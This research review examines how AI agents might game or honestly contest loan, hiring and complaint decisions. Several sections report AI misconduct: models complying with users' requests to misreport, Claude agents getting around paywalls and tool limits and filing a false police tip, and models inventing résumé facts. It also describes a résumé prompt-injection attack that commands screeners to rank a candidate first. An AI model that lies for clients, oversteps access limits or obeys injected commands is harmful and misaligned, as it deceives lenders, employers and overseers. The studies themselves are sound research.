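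*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that blocks an agent's action when a requirement isn't met, for example when the agent hasn't looked up the user or obtained confirmation. The paper compares denials with and without a reason. Across five models, adding the reason cut blocked attempts from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions from which agents recovered rose from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent (p = 0.02). Agents that were told what was missing more often supplied it and tried again.

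This directly supports the first two links of the chain, at least on a small scale. Over 90 per cent of the denied actions still never succeeded, and the overall rise in completed tasks, from 68.9 to 70.9 per cent, could be due to chance. The agents in the examples of recovery also acted honestly. An agent that obtains a missing confirmation has served the rule's purpose, much like an applicant who adds a second salary missing from the form.

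Agents differ in how readily they stop after a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that their search tool couldn't answer, and had the tool refuse instead of returning irrelevant pages. Two Qwen models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then declined to answer 84 per cent of the time on average, up from 24 per cent when the tool returned irrelevant pages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which are newer and more capable, declined only 3.2 per cent of the time, up from 1.4. An instruction in the prompt had more effect on those two, raising the figure to 17.3 per cent. Answering a question after a failed search isn't the same as reapplying for a loan, but these results are a reason not to assume from tests on weaker models that a refusal will make a current agent give up.

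No published experiment appears to have let an agent apply to a simulated lender, receive a reason for refusal and apply again, with the choice of improving the applicant's finances, gaming the criteria or lying. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give agents for identical applicants a refusal with no reason, the main reason, or a description of what would have led to approval, then record which applicants were approved and whose simulated finances had improved. Without the second measurement, researchers couldn't tell whether reasons raised the approval rate by helping people improve their finances or by helping agents cheat.

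### What clients ask for and what machines will do

An applicant who would never enter a false figure on a form might still tell an agent to do whatever it takes. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which people report ten die rolls and earn one cent per point. An honest report paid 35 cents, and ten sixes paid 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

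| How people made their reports | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated more when they could give the machine less explicit instructions. A rule that turns every die roll into a six is an obvious lie, whereas people who set a dial towards profit leave the details to the machine. In a second study, 801 participants chose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were nearly the same.

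Someone who tells an agent to "enter €10,000, although I owe €19,000" has in effect written a rule. A slider marked "chance of approval" would work more like the dial. The companies that design agents therefore have a good deal of influence over how often their clients cheat. When participants gave free-text instructions, the usual way to address a language model, only about a quarter of their requests were dishonest by their own account. In the die-roll game, there was no good evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from human assistants.

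The assistants' behaviour differed much more. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. About half of the human assistants refused such requests and reported honestly, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tax return, which is closer to a loan application because cheating involves a false figure on a form and has a victim. Participants earned money in a sorting task and had to declare it, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. The models complied with roughly 60 per cent of requests for full cheating in this task. People complied with about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests across the two tasks.

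Warnings reduced cheating, but how much depended on their wording and position. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the client's message, worked best. General reminders about fairness and integrity were much less effective, particularly when they were in the developer's background instructions. General reminders are easier for developers, though, because one can cover every kind of form, while each kind would need its own explicit ban. A lender can't add anything to its applicants' private instructions. It could print a warning on the application form for the agent to read, but these experiments didn't test whether that works.

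The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. But newer models don't necessarily do better, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings. Market pressure could also reduce refusals, because a company whose agent refuses to lie might lose clients to one whose agent will. In a supplementary study, people who saw agents' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents. They were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

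However, 74 per cent of participants in each of the two language-model studies said they would rather do the task themselves next time. Reporting a die roll takes seconds, though, and people may feel differently about a mortgage application. The game also had no lender to check the answers and no penalty for lying. It shows that people will ask for false claims and that these models would make them, but not that the claims would go undetected if a lender asked for bank statements.

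### What agents have done without being asked

Agents sometimes overstep without being told to act dishonestly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites. Some worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Others exploited a basic software flaw, got around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching pages, or submitted a sensitive form they should have left alone. Several of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year.

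The most relevant case for a gatekeeper involves a form. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, though it had no client who stood to gain from the lie. An agent completing a loan form might similarly invent a missing figure.

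Unlike the experiments above, these cases involved live websites, and at least one of the models is fairly recent. But a paywall or a technical limit isn't a judgement about an applicant, and no agent was trying to reverse a refusal. It also isn't possible to say how common the behaviour is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents or transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs affected. The company has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such actions.

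Anthropic found most of the cases by reading transcripts of the models' actions. A lender that discovers a false figure has only the form, so it can't tell whether the client told the agent to lie, gave it a goal that encouraged lying, or never knew about the lie.

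## Studies of applications and posts written with AI

The die-roll and tax experiments showed what language models will write for a client, but no lender or employer read the result. Once AI can easily rewrite any text, a gatekeeper that reads text has two problems. Good writing may stop distinguishing good applicants, and an agent that learns why it failed can rewrite until it passes. Researchers have studied the first problem far more than the second. In most of their studies, the writer never hears back from the gatekeeper, so the results show the effect of easy rewriting but not what an explanation adds.

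### Loan requests rewritten by ChatGPT

The American lending platform Prosper once let borrowers explain in their own words why they wanted a loan. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 231,144 requests posted between April 2007 and October 2008. Lenders funded 19,484 of them, and 35 per cent of the funded loans defaulted. These borrowers had no AI, so the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite their descriptions to make the text clear, the reason compelling and the borrower seem trustworthy.

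Online raters then read 120 of the descriptions in both versions without knowing which was which. The rewrites scored 2.3 points higher for writing quality (up from 5.3) and 1.5 points higher for willingness to lend (up from 4.5), both on scales from 1 to 10. The raters needed no lending experience and had no money at stake.

Most of the changes improve presentation, correcting the spelling and keeping the borrower's facts the same. But some rewrites also add claims. One borrower wrote, with several misspellings, about clearing expensive card debts before starting a business. ChatGPT added that "my financial prudence is unquestionably apparent". Little in the original supported this claim, and a lender can't check it.

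To estimate the effect on lending, the researchers trained a model to predict repayment from the text and *hard information*, such as credit grade, income and past delinquencies. Only funded loans have a repayment record, so the researchers also corrected for the kinds of borrower that past lenders had rejected. The table shows how lending based on the model's predictions performed on loans not used in training.

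| Situation | Return on investment | Rate of wrong approvals | Rate of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 23.9% | 6.8% | 21.7% |
| Rewritten texts, lender unprepared | 14.5% | 15.1% | 18.9% |
| Rewritten texts, lender retrained on them | 20.6% | 12.2% | 19.9% |

A model that ignored the text returned 14.4 per cent, so an unprepared lender gained almost nothing from reading the rewritten descriptions. Borrowers with weak credit had originally written more like one another than borrowers with strong credit had. Rewriting made the descriptions more alike within every credit grade and narrowed the difference between grades, which probably explains why reading them helped so little.

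The size of the loss depends on the measure used. The chance that the model ranked a repaid loan above a defaulted one was 75.0 per cent with the original text and 74.1 per cent without any text, so by this measure the text added little that could be lost.

Cong and colleagues attribute the partial recovery after retraining to a shift towards hard information, whose weight in the model rose from 84 to 88 per cent. This can't be the whole explanation, since a lender using only hard information earned 14.4 per cent. Perhaps the rewritten texts still contain useful facts, such as a borrower's monthly expenses. The comparison may also be slightly unfair, because the model that used no text was a different type of model.

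The effect of retraining also depends on what the model is trained to do. The researchers built a second model that imitated the past decisions of Prosper's lenders instead of predicting repayment. It returned 6.2 per cent on the original texts, 5.2 per cent on the rewritten ones, and only 2.1 per cent after retraining on the rewritten ones. The paper says such lenders' adjustment more or less restores the earlier efficiency, but in these figures retraining reduced the return further. A lender that retrains its system to reproduce its own past approvals could make its losses worse.

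In the simulated market, rewriting loan descriptions with AI raised almost every borrower's chance of funding, no matter how many others did it. All borrowers therefore ended up using AI, even though the benefit was smallest when everyone did. Borrowers with good credit gained the most. However, no real borrower chose or edited a rewrite, and Prosper no longer asks for these descriptions.

### Cover letters on a freelance market

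Freelancer.com provides evidence from real applicants who used AI. Employers there post small jobs, and workers respond with a price and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model graded how well the proposals fitted the job post, on a scale from 0 to 18.

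Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. From late March 2024, it helped only as much as bidding $15 less. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of one point on the scale fell more steeply, from about $9 to about $3, going by the study's estimates.

In the earlier period, employers had good reason to value tailored proposals, because workers who spent longer on an application tailored it better and were also more likely to complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time to write. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether a hired worker would do the job well.

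Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but the number employers considered rose only from about 12 to about 17. This is consistent with the large increase in easily produced applications that Shahidi and colleagues expected, though the study doesn't establish how much of the increase AI caused.

Galdin and Silbert also fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then used it to simulate the market without proposals. In this simulation, the most able fifth of workers won jobs 19 per cent less often, and the least able fifth won them 14 per cent more often. Employers were about as well off as before, because average wages fell by 5 per cent. The simulation is more extreme than the real market, where tailoring kept some of its value. It also relies on the model to infer each worker's ability.

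In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of the platform's AI tool in April 2023, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the others served as a comparison group. The researchers measured tailoring by the keywords that a cover letter shared with the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and access to it most helped workers who had previously written generic letters. Access also seemed to raise the chance of an employer's reply by about 5 per cent, but this result did not hold up in robustness checks.

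After the tool's launch, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply weakened by 52 per cent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with replies weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for the rest, so workers who wrote their own letters also lost part of the benefit of tailoring. Employers could not see who had used the tool, but the larger drop for letters written with it may mean they recognised some of them. Employers also gave 22 per cent more weight to reputation scores when deciding whom to contact, which could make it harder for newcomers to get started.

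This before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect on employers from that of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the tool's launch. Employers could also still see some of the workers' effort, as those who spent more time editing the AI's draft received more offers, although most workers submitted it with little or no change.

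The same letter can be presentation or gaming, depending on who sends it. A good programmer with poor English can use an AI writing tool to present true facts better. A worker who has barely looked at the job post can use it to send an equally well-tailored letter, which the employer will take as a sign of care. Every sentence may be true in both letters, so the employer couldn't tell the two workers apart by checking the facts.

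The two studies used the same platform, so they support each other less than their size suggests. Neither tested what happens when employers give reasons for a rejection.

### Screeners that react to wording

People made the hiring decisions on Freelancer.com. When a language model screens résumés instead, even wording unrelated to the applicant's effort or skill can affect the result.

For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five forms: a plain bulleted list, a wordier version, a version in paragraphs, one polished in the style of AI, and one slightly scrambled, as if by a faulty file conversion. An automated check removed the few versions that changed the evidence of competence. Six small open models then scored each résumé separately,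 and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of pairs of candidates.

Changing the form of the résumés changed the decision in 28.5 to 45.6 per cent of these comparisons, depending on the model. The best screener, a version of Llama 3.1, gave the stronger candidate the higher score 78 per cent of the time but changed its decision in 30 per cent of comparisons. Two simple keyword-matching programs changed their decisions in only 4 and 5 per cent of comparisons, but they gave the stronger candidate the higher score less than half the time.

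Only the presentation of the résumés changed, and the result shows that these screeners are unstable. If an employer allowed repeat applications, an agent could submit the same true facts in several forms until one got a favorable score. The result doesn't show that polishing a résumé helps, because both résumés in a pair were changed in the same way, and a changed decision could correct an earlier mistake.

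AI screeners can also consistently favor their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, then asked the models to choose between versions. Most favored their own text over the human version, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

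The models were less consistent when choosing between their own text and another model's. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favored its own, but GPT-4o had no consistent preference. An applicant might therefore gain a good deal from using any popular model, but only sometimes gain more from using the same one as the employer. Using AI to write clearly is presentation, but choosing a model because the employer's screener favors its style is gaming, since that choice tells the employer nothing about the applicant. An agent company could learn which model works best by comparing its clients' results, even if employers gave no reasons for their decisions.

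Employers can use simple measures to reduce an AI screener's preference for AI text over human text. Xu and colleagues tried telling the screener to ignore where a résumé came from, and combining its vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These measures reduced the preference by 17 to 63 per cent.

### Text addressed to the screener

Some applicants add text meant to influence the software, a practice known as *prompt injection*. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds in a ranking of ten candidates for an IT support job: a sentence of general praise for the candidate, and a command to rank the candidate above everyone else, whatever the résumé contained. Real applicants have reportedly hidden such text by making it white, but the researchers simply added it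 to the résumé.

The table shows the average number of places gained when one candidate did this. In the mixed group, half of the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five.

| Candidate | Screener | Praise | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Five years, mixed group | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
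| Five years, mixed group | GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Ten years, mixed group | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ten years, mixed group | GPT-4o mini | 0.1 | 1.0 |

More experienced candidates gained less partly because they had less room to rise. But a less experienced candidate who gains six places out of ten will usually overtake better candidates.

The praise is gaming, because it adds no qualification and a human reader would probably discount it. The command is meant to deceive the software, since it is written to look like an instruction from the employer. Improving how the screener judges candidates may not be enough to stop the command from working. The employer also has to prevent the screener from obeying text in a résumé, or remove any commands before the screener reads it.

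The advantage shrank as more of the ten candidates used the same trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equally qualified candidates, the advantage was close to zero once about eight used it. An agent that used the trick for every client would therefore achieve little if most applicants were its clients, but could do much more harm if it had only a few clients among many honest applicants.

Baxi and colleagues suggest giving less weight to free-form self-promotion and looking more closely at candidates near the cut-off. The experiment used one job and short fixed sentences, so the number of places gained could be quite different with other jobs or wording.

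### When a rewrite becomes a false statement

An applicant can also submit a false claim without knowing it. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had three small language models rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job advertisements. Without safeguards, the models introduced an average of 2.5 to 5.4 detected errors per résumé.

Most of the errors involved cloud computing services. In one case, the model replaced the Amazon data tools a candidate had used with Microsoft's. Other rewrites claimed that people had used software that did not yet exist when they held the job. The researchers had designed the advertisements to provoke such mistakes, so ordinary ones would probably cause fewer. But their automated checks could not catch an invented sales figure or an exaggerated achievement.

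Instructions to preserve the facts removed every detected error for one model at its most predictable setting. The full set of safeguards, which included checks on dates and the number of bullet points, left 0.04 to 0.24 errors per résumé across all models and settings tested. These figures overstate the improvement, because one safeguard used the same code as the test for cloud services and so removed exactly the errors the test could find. Errors involving software that didn't exist yet, for which the safeguard and the test were separate, fell by 50 to 95 per cent.

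These résumés contain false statements, whether or not the applicant meant to deceive. They also show how a specific explanation from an employer could do harm. If an employer explains that a candidate lacks experience with Microsoft's tools, a careless agent may add that experience to the résumé. An agent that first asked its client about such experience could use the same explanation to present the client's real experience better.

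### Writers that receive feedback

Erol, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Synapse*, come closer to testing an agent that learns from a gatekeeper. Their system searches for a better résumé as follows:

1. A language model produces eight versions of the applicant's résumé.
2. A scoring program rates how well each version matches a set of job posts.
3. The two best versions survive unchanged, and the others compete for places in the next round, with higher scores favored.
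4. The language model rewrites and combines the survivors, and the process repeats for five rounds.

The score rose by an average of 68 per cent across 100 résumés, each matched to five job posts. It could not fall, because the best versions were always kept, but the size of the increase shows that a writer can exploit a score without knowing the reasons behind it.

The result is hard to apply to a real employer. The researchers scored the résumés with their own matching program, which based 70 per cent of the score on similarity between the résumé and the job post. The program returned a number and no explanation. Erol and colleagues report no comparison with a writer that made as many versions without seeing scores, so it is unclear how much the feedback helped. They also do not report checking whether the résumés stayed true. Some of the gain could come from inventing skills listed in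 the job posts, the kind of error Indukuri and Agrawal found.

An employer is also unlikely to score dozens of versions of one person's résumé. To test that many versions, an agent would need a working copy of the screener or a service that scores drafts. Some résumé tools do this, but their scores help only if the tool judges résumés much as the employer does.

In Indukuri and Agrawal's system, a second language model reviews each rewritten résumé, and if it rejects one, its written reasons go into the next attempt. But this reviewer is part of the applicant's own tool, and the tests counted only errors. The 25 résumés contained four detected errors without the reviewer and three with it, a difference too small to be meaningful.

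A writer could also use published research to learn what gatekeepers reward. In one version of the loan experiment, Cong and colleagues told ChatGPT to correct mistakes, use advanced vocabulary and adopt a more positive tone, because earlier studies had linked such features to funding. The texts became longer and more formal than in the main version, but their tone was only 2.3 per cent more positive than the originals', compared with 6.2 per cent without this guidance. Asking for a feature that lenders favour therefore didn't guarantee more of it. The comparison covered only features of the text, so it doesn't show whether the guidance would have led to more loans.

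None of these writers received an employer's or lender's reason for refusal, so how much a typical notice would add is still unknown.

### AI-text detectors and blocked posts

A gatekeeper could try to exclude AI-written text instead of judging it, using *AI-text detectors*, which estimate whether a machine wrote a passage. Gatekeepers rarely need to know this, because a borrower who used ChatGPT may still repay, and whether a post is abusive doesn't depend on who wrote it.

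Cui and colleagues call current detectors error-prone and unreliable, citing a 2023 evaluation. They identified letters written with AI from the platform's records of who had clicked on the tool, which an ordinary employer doesn't have. Their study therefore doesn't measure any detector's error rate, but its usage figures help show what a given error rate would mean.

After the launch, workers wrote 16.8 per cent of letters with the tool. Suppose all the other letters were written without AI, and a detector catches 80 per cent of the AI-written letters but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. (Both rates are invented.) Out of 1,000 letters, it would flag 134 written with AI and 42 written without it, so almost a quarter of the flags would be false. If AI users rewrote their letters and halved the detection rate, the detector would flag only 67 of theirs but still flag 42 written without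 AI, so almost two-fifths of the flags would be false.

A detector that highlights suspect passages gives the writer a more useful explanation. Someone falsely accused can respond to the highlighted passages, for example by producing an earlier draft, but an agent can use the same highlights to rewrite only those passages. The new version might pass, but it would still be machine-written, so the change is gaming if the rule requires human writing.

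Filters for abusive posts are different because rewriting a post can remove the abuse. But if a platform counts only how many posts pass on the second attempt, it can't tell whether users deleted their insults or disguised them. To measure the effect of its explanations, it could highlight the offending phrase for randomly chosen users, then have people judge whether the revised posts from both groups still break the rules.

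The success rate of appeals is an imperfect measure of how often a filter is wrong, because users choose whether to appeal. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly blocked users appeal, but only 5 per cent of the correctly blocked users do, the platform receives 95 appeals and should uphold 50. The success rate is then 53 per cent, although the filter was wrong about only 10 per cent of the posts it blocked. If agents made appealing so easy that every blocked user did it, the success rate would fall to 10 per cent without any change in the filter, and reviewers would have over ten times as many appeals to read.

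## Records from complaint, dispute and appeal systems

Complaint systems record what happened when millions of people contested a decision or the data behind it. The largest set of records is about American credit reports. Lenders use these reports in their models, so a borrower who gets an entry removed can change a lending decision without dealing with the lender.

### How a dispute can remove a true debt

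A dispute can remove a genuine debt from a credit report and raise the borrower's score if the company that reported the debt doesn't confirm it in time. This might happen when a card company has sold the debt to a collector that has no paperwork or doesn't think one debt is worth a reply. The borrower can dispute the debt with each of the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.

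A false claim of identity theft can work faster, because a separate rule gives the bureaus only four days to block entries that a thief created. Fraud specialists call the removal of true debts by such means *credit washing*. It is hard for a lender to notice because, after a successful dispute, the credit report no longer contradicts a borrower who understates their debts on a form.

Borrowers can also complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards complaints to the companies concerned. A company has 15 days to respond, or 60 if it first sends an interim explanation. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the national credit bureaus generally treated complaints about wrong information as disputes or as requests to block an entry. A complaint can therefore start the dispute process while the CFPB monitors it.

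### Complaint volumes and their causes

| Year | Complaints to the CFPB |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Credit and consumer reports accounted for 5.8 million of the CFPB's complaints in 2025, up from about 155,000 in 2019. Complaints about everything else roughly quadrupled, from about 200,000 to 830,000. There were fewer people complaining than complaints, because one submission can name up to four companies and the CFPB counts a complaint for each.

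In a statement on its complaint system, the CFPB blames the growth on several overlapping causes:

- credit repair companies that use the complaint process as a business tool
- social media influencers who encourage followers to complain
- AI tools that "may act as an individual's agent"
- new businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information

The annual report adds that language models and AI agents help "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints. But the CFPB doesn't estimate how many complaints each cause produced, and AI can't explain the whole trend, because complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) instead attributes the growth in complaints to the many errors in credit reports and people's frustration with the usual ways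 of correcting them.

The outcomes don't settle this disagreement. The three credit bureaus closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025, which usually means that a bureau changed something on the report. The increase implies that either many of the additional complaints were sound or the bureaus removed many accurate entries. However, the CFPB found that companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief, so some of the increase may only reflect how they labelled their responses.

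### Copied complaints

The most detailed evidence of organised complaints comes from *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, published in August 2026 on Frank on Fraud, a fraud specialist's blog. The blogger had the AI model Claude Fable compare 3.8 million complaint narratives, the passages in which people describe their problem, that the CFPB published between March 2015 and July 2026. The analysis found that, apart from capitalisation and spacing, 59.3 per cent of the narratives published in 2025 were identical to another complaint, up from 3.2 per cent in 2015.

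One narrative from February 2024 describes identity theft in florid phrases such as "unseen hands" and "a thief in the night". Over the next 309 days, 5,097 other people in 32 states submitted the same narrative. The most common template, a privacy notice citing the credit reporting law, appeared 93,287 times, and 30,110 of the copies contained the same grammatical mistake. Sellers offered the template online for $5 to $15.

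The 59.3 per cent probably overstates the use of templates. Someone with the same error on three credit reports can complain about all three bureaus in a single submission, which may produce three identical narratives. The blog post describes no correction for this. But these duplicates can't explain the most popular templates. The 204 templates that were each used at least 1,000 times account for 886,847 complaints, almost a quarter of all the narratives.

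These figures are good evidence of copying, but exact copies are a poor measure of AI use. People can paste a template without using AI, even if a chatbot wrote the original, as may have happened with the story about the thief in the night. Agents can easily write a new version for each client, so if they replaced templates, the share of exact copies would fall even if people made just as many false claims.

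Copying doesn't prove that a claim is false. Two people with the same problem can use the same letter, and real victims of identity theft may use a template because they don't know which law to cite. Still, it is unlikely that more than 5,000 people all wrote truthfully and independently in the same style. Someone would have to check their accounts to find out how many had really been victims.

According to the blog post, 45.8 per cent of complaints that used templates ended in non-monetary relief, compared with 20.6 per cent for "the general population". The post doesn't explain which complaints the second figure covers, which matters because relief rates vary widely by product. In the CFPB's figures for 2025, companies gave non-monetary relief in 40 per cent of complaints about credit and consumer reports, but in only 5 per cent of those about bank accounts and 3 per cent of those about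 mortgages. If most complaints that use templates are about credit reports, they would do better than the average complaint even if the wording made no difference. Their advantage over the 40 per cent figure is only about 6 percentage points, which differences in year or company might also explain.

### Complaints written with AI

Two studies have tried to identify AI-written complaints. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, which covers 687,241 complaints from January 2022 to August 2024, estimated that AI had helped to write about 18 per cent of the text. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, used a commercial detector and counted a complaint as AI-written only if the detector put the likelihood at 99 per cent or higher. By this stricter test, the share of complaints written by AI rose from almost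 nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8 per cent by March 2024.

Companies gave some form of relief in 49.3 per cent of the complaints that were probably AI-written and 39.9 per cent of those that were probably human-written. People who use AI may differ from others in ways that affect their chances, so Shin and colleagues also compared ZIP codes by how many households had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Neither figure predicted relief before ChatGPT's release, but both predicted AI use afterwards. From this they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). They also found that the people who used AI would have been less likely than average to get relief without it.

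This method works only if internet access and language affected relief through AI use alone. The test on older data can't rule out another change that reached the same places after ChatGPT's release. Credit-washing templates are a plausible example. They spread on social media in 2023, and Frank on Fraud found them concentrated in certain ZIP codes. If AI wrote a template, the detector would count every pasted copy as AI use, and some of the apparent benefit of AI could come from the template's legal demands. Shin and colleagues controlled for the state, the type of complaint and the meaning of the text, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

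Their experiments avoid this problem by keeping the facts of each complaint the same. ChatGPT edited 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional. People acting as complaint handlers then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money. Editing raised the ratings by 0.31 points among 301 members of the public and 0.32 among 303 people who had worked in finance. The increase was 0.17 in a third experiment, which used new complaints whose length stayed about the same after editing.

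These effects are sizeable, given that complaints that had actually won money scored only about 0.5 points higher in a pilot study than those that hadn't. But the handlers faced no consequences for being generous, and they judged offers of money, whereas relief on credit reports is almost always non-monetary.

The experiments show that better presentation can win relief. This helps people who have sound complaints but write badly, and it may reduce an existing inequality. Ballard Spahr's *The hidden costs of financial services* (2025) presents research in which regulatory scrutiny led companies to compensate more people, but better-off consumers gained disproportionately. Polished writing would also help unfounded complaints. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators offer writing help on their complaint forms and check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts the same way.

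### When AI decides the complaint

Companies may also use AI to decide complaints, which could change how much polished writing helps. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible remedy. Two language models were told to rewrite real CFPB complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, while preserving every fact. The three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

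Style had little effect on average. In tests on 1,000 new complaints, the rate of monetary remedies differed between groups by at most half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of the time. As with the unstable résumé screeners, an agent could exploit this inconsistency if the company let people resubmit freely. Converting every complaint to a standard style before the decision removed most of GPT-4o-mini's differences by education and class, but didn't make individual decisions more consistent.

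Changes to the facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changes in style. Priest intended this comparison to check that the systems paid attention to relevant facts, and they did. One edit added a documented bank error and a dollar loss to complaints that had mentioned neither, and the systems had only the text to judge by. This suggests that a dishonest agent would gain far more by inventing such an error than by improving the grammar, unless the company asked to see the document.

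### Errors that remain on the report

Unlike a credit washer, Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, was disputing a genuine error. ProPublica reports that her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan appeared on her credit report and cut her score by about 85 points. She disputed it twice with the credit bureaus, then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. She tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible for it. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it didn't believe the request came from her. In January 2026 she sued all three bureaus.

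Wrongly deleting a record from a credit report can do as much harm as adding a false debt. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, had a decade of mortgage payments deleted from his report. Lenders then told him that he didn't have enough years of credit, and he couldn't refinance his home or car.

ProPublica also found that the share of complaints ending in relief had fallen sharply at two of the bureaus. Experian resolved nearly 20 per cent of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1 per cent in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax, which had agreed to reforms and continuing oversight in a settlement with the CFPB, showed no similar decline. The total number of complaints that ended in relief could still rise in 2025 because complaints had doubled and the number Equifax resolved with relief mostly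 grew with them.

The falls in relief rates coincided with deep cuts at the CFPB. Under the previous administration, the agency had threatened companies with fines and lawsuits, and relief rates had risen to about ten times their 2020 level. Complainants' honesty is unlikely to have changed so sharply in both directions, or to have fallen at Experian but not at Equifax. Pressure from the regulator is a more plausible explanation. The bureaus instead blame illegitimate complaints from credit repair companies, and TransUnion says it now redirects third-party complaints without enough documentation to another channel. Both explanations may be partly right, but under either one, relief rates do not measure the share of complaints that were true.

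The bureaus' suspicions are no better a measure. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected the consumer of fraud, and one national bureau returned over 90 per cent of them. The three bureaus hold similar records and often receive complaints from the same people, so such a large difference probably reflects that bureau's policy more than its complainants.

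Checking each claim properly would take far more staff. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items. To examine every item by hand, each worker would have had to check about 890 per working day. TransUnion says it has since added staff. An agent that files more disputes makes this problem worse for everyone in the queue, including people like Sheppard.

### New hurdles for complainants

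The CFPB changed its complaint portal in three steps during 2026. On 4 February it added notices telling people to dispute credit report errors with the credit bureau first. According to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, users must attest that they have done so and that their information is true. On 24 June the CFPB announced a wider overhaul, which included checking the email addresses and mobile numbers of people who create online accounts and telling third parties more clearly that they must disclose their involvement. It was also considering letting the bureaus return complaints from people who hadn't filed a dispute first, or who appeared to be abusing the system. On 14 August it stopped publishing complaint narratives, arguing that they give only one side and that it has no practical way to verify them.

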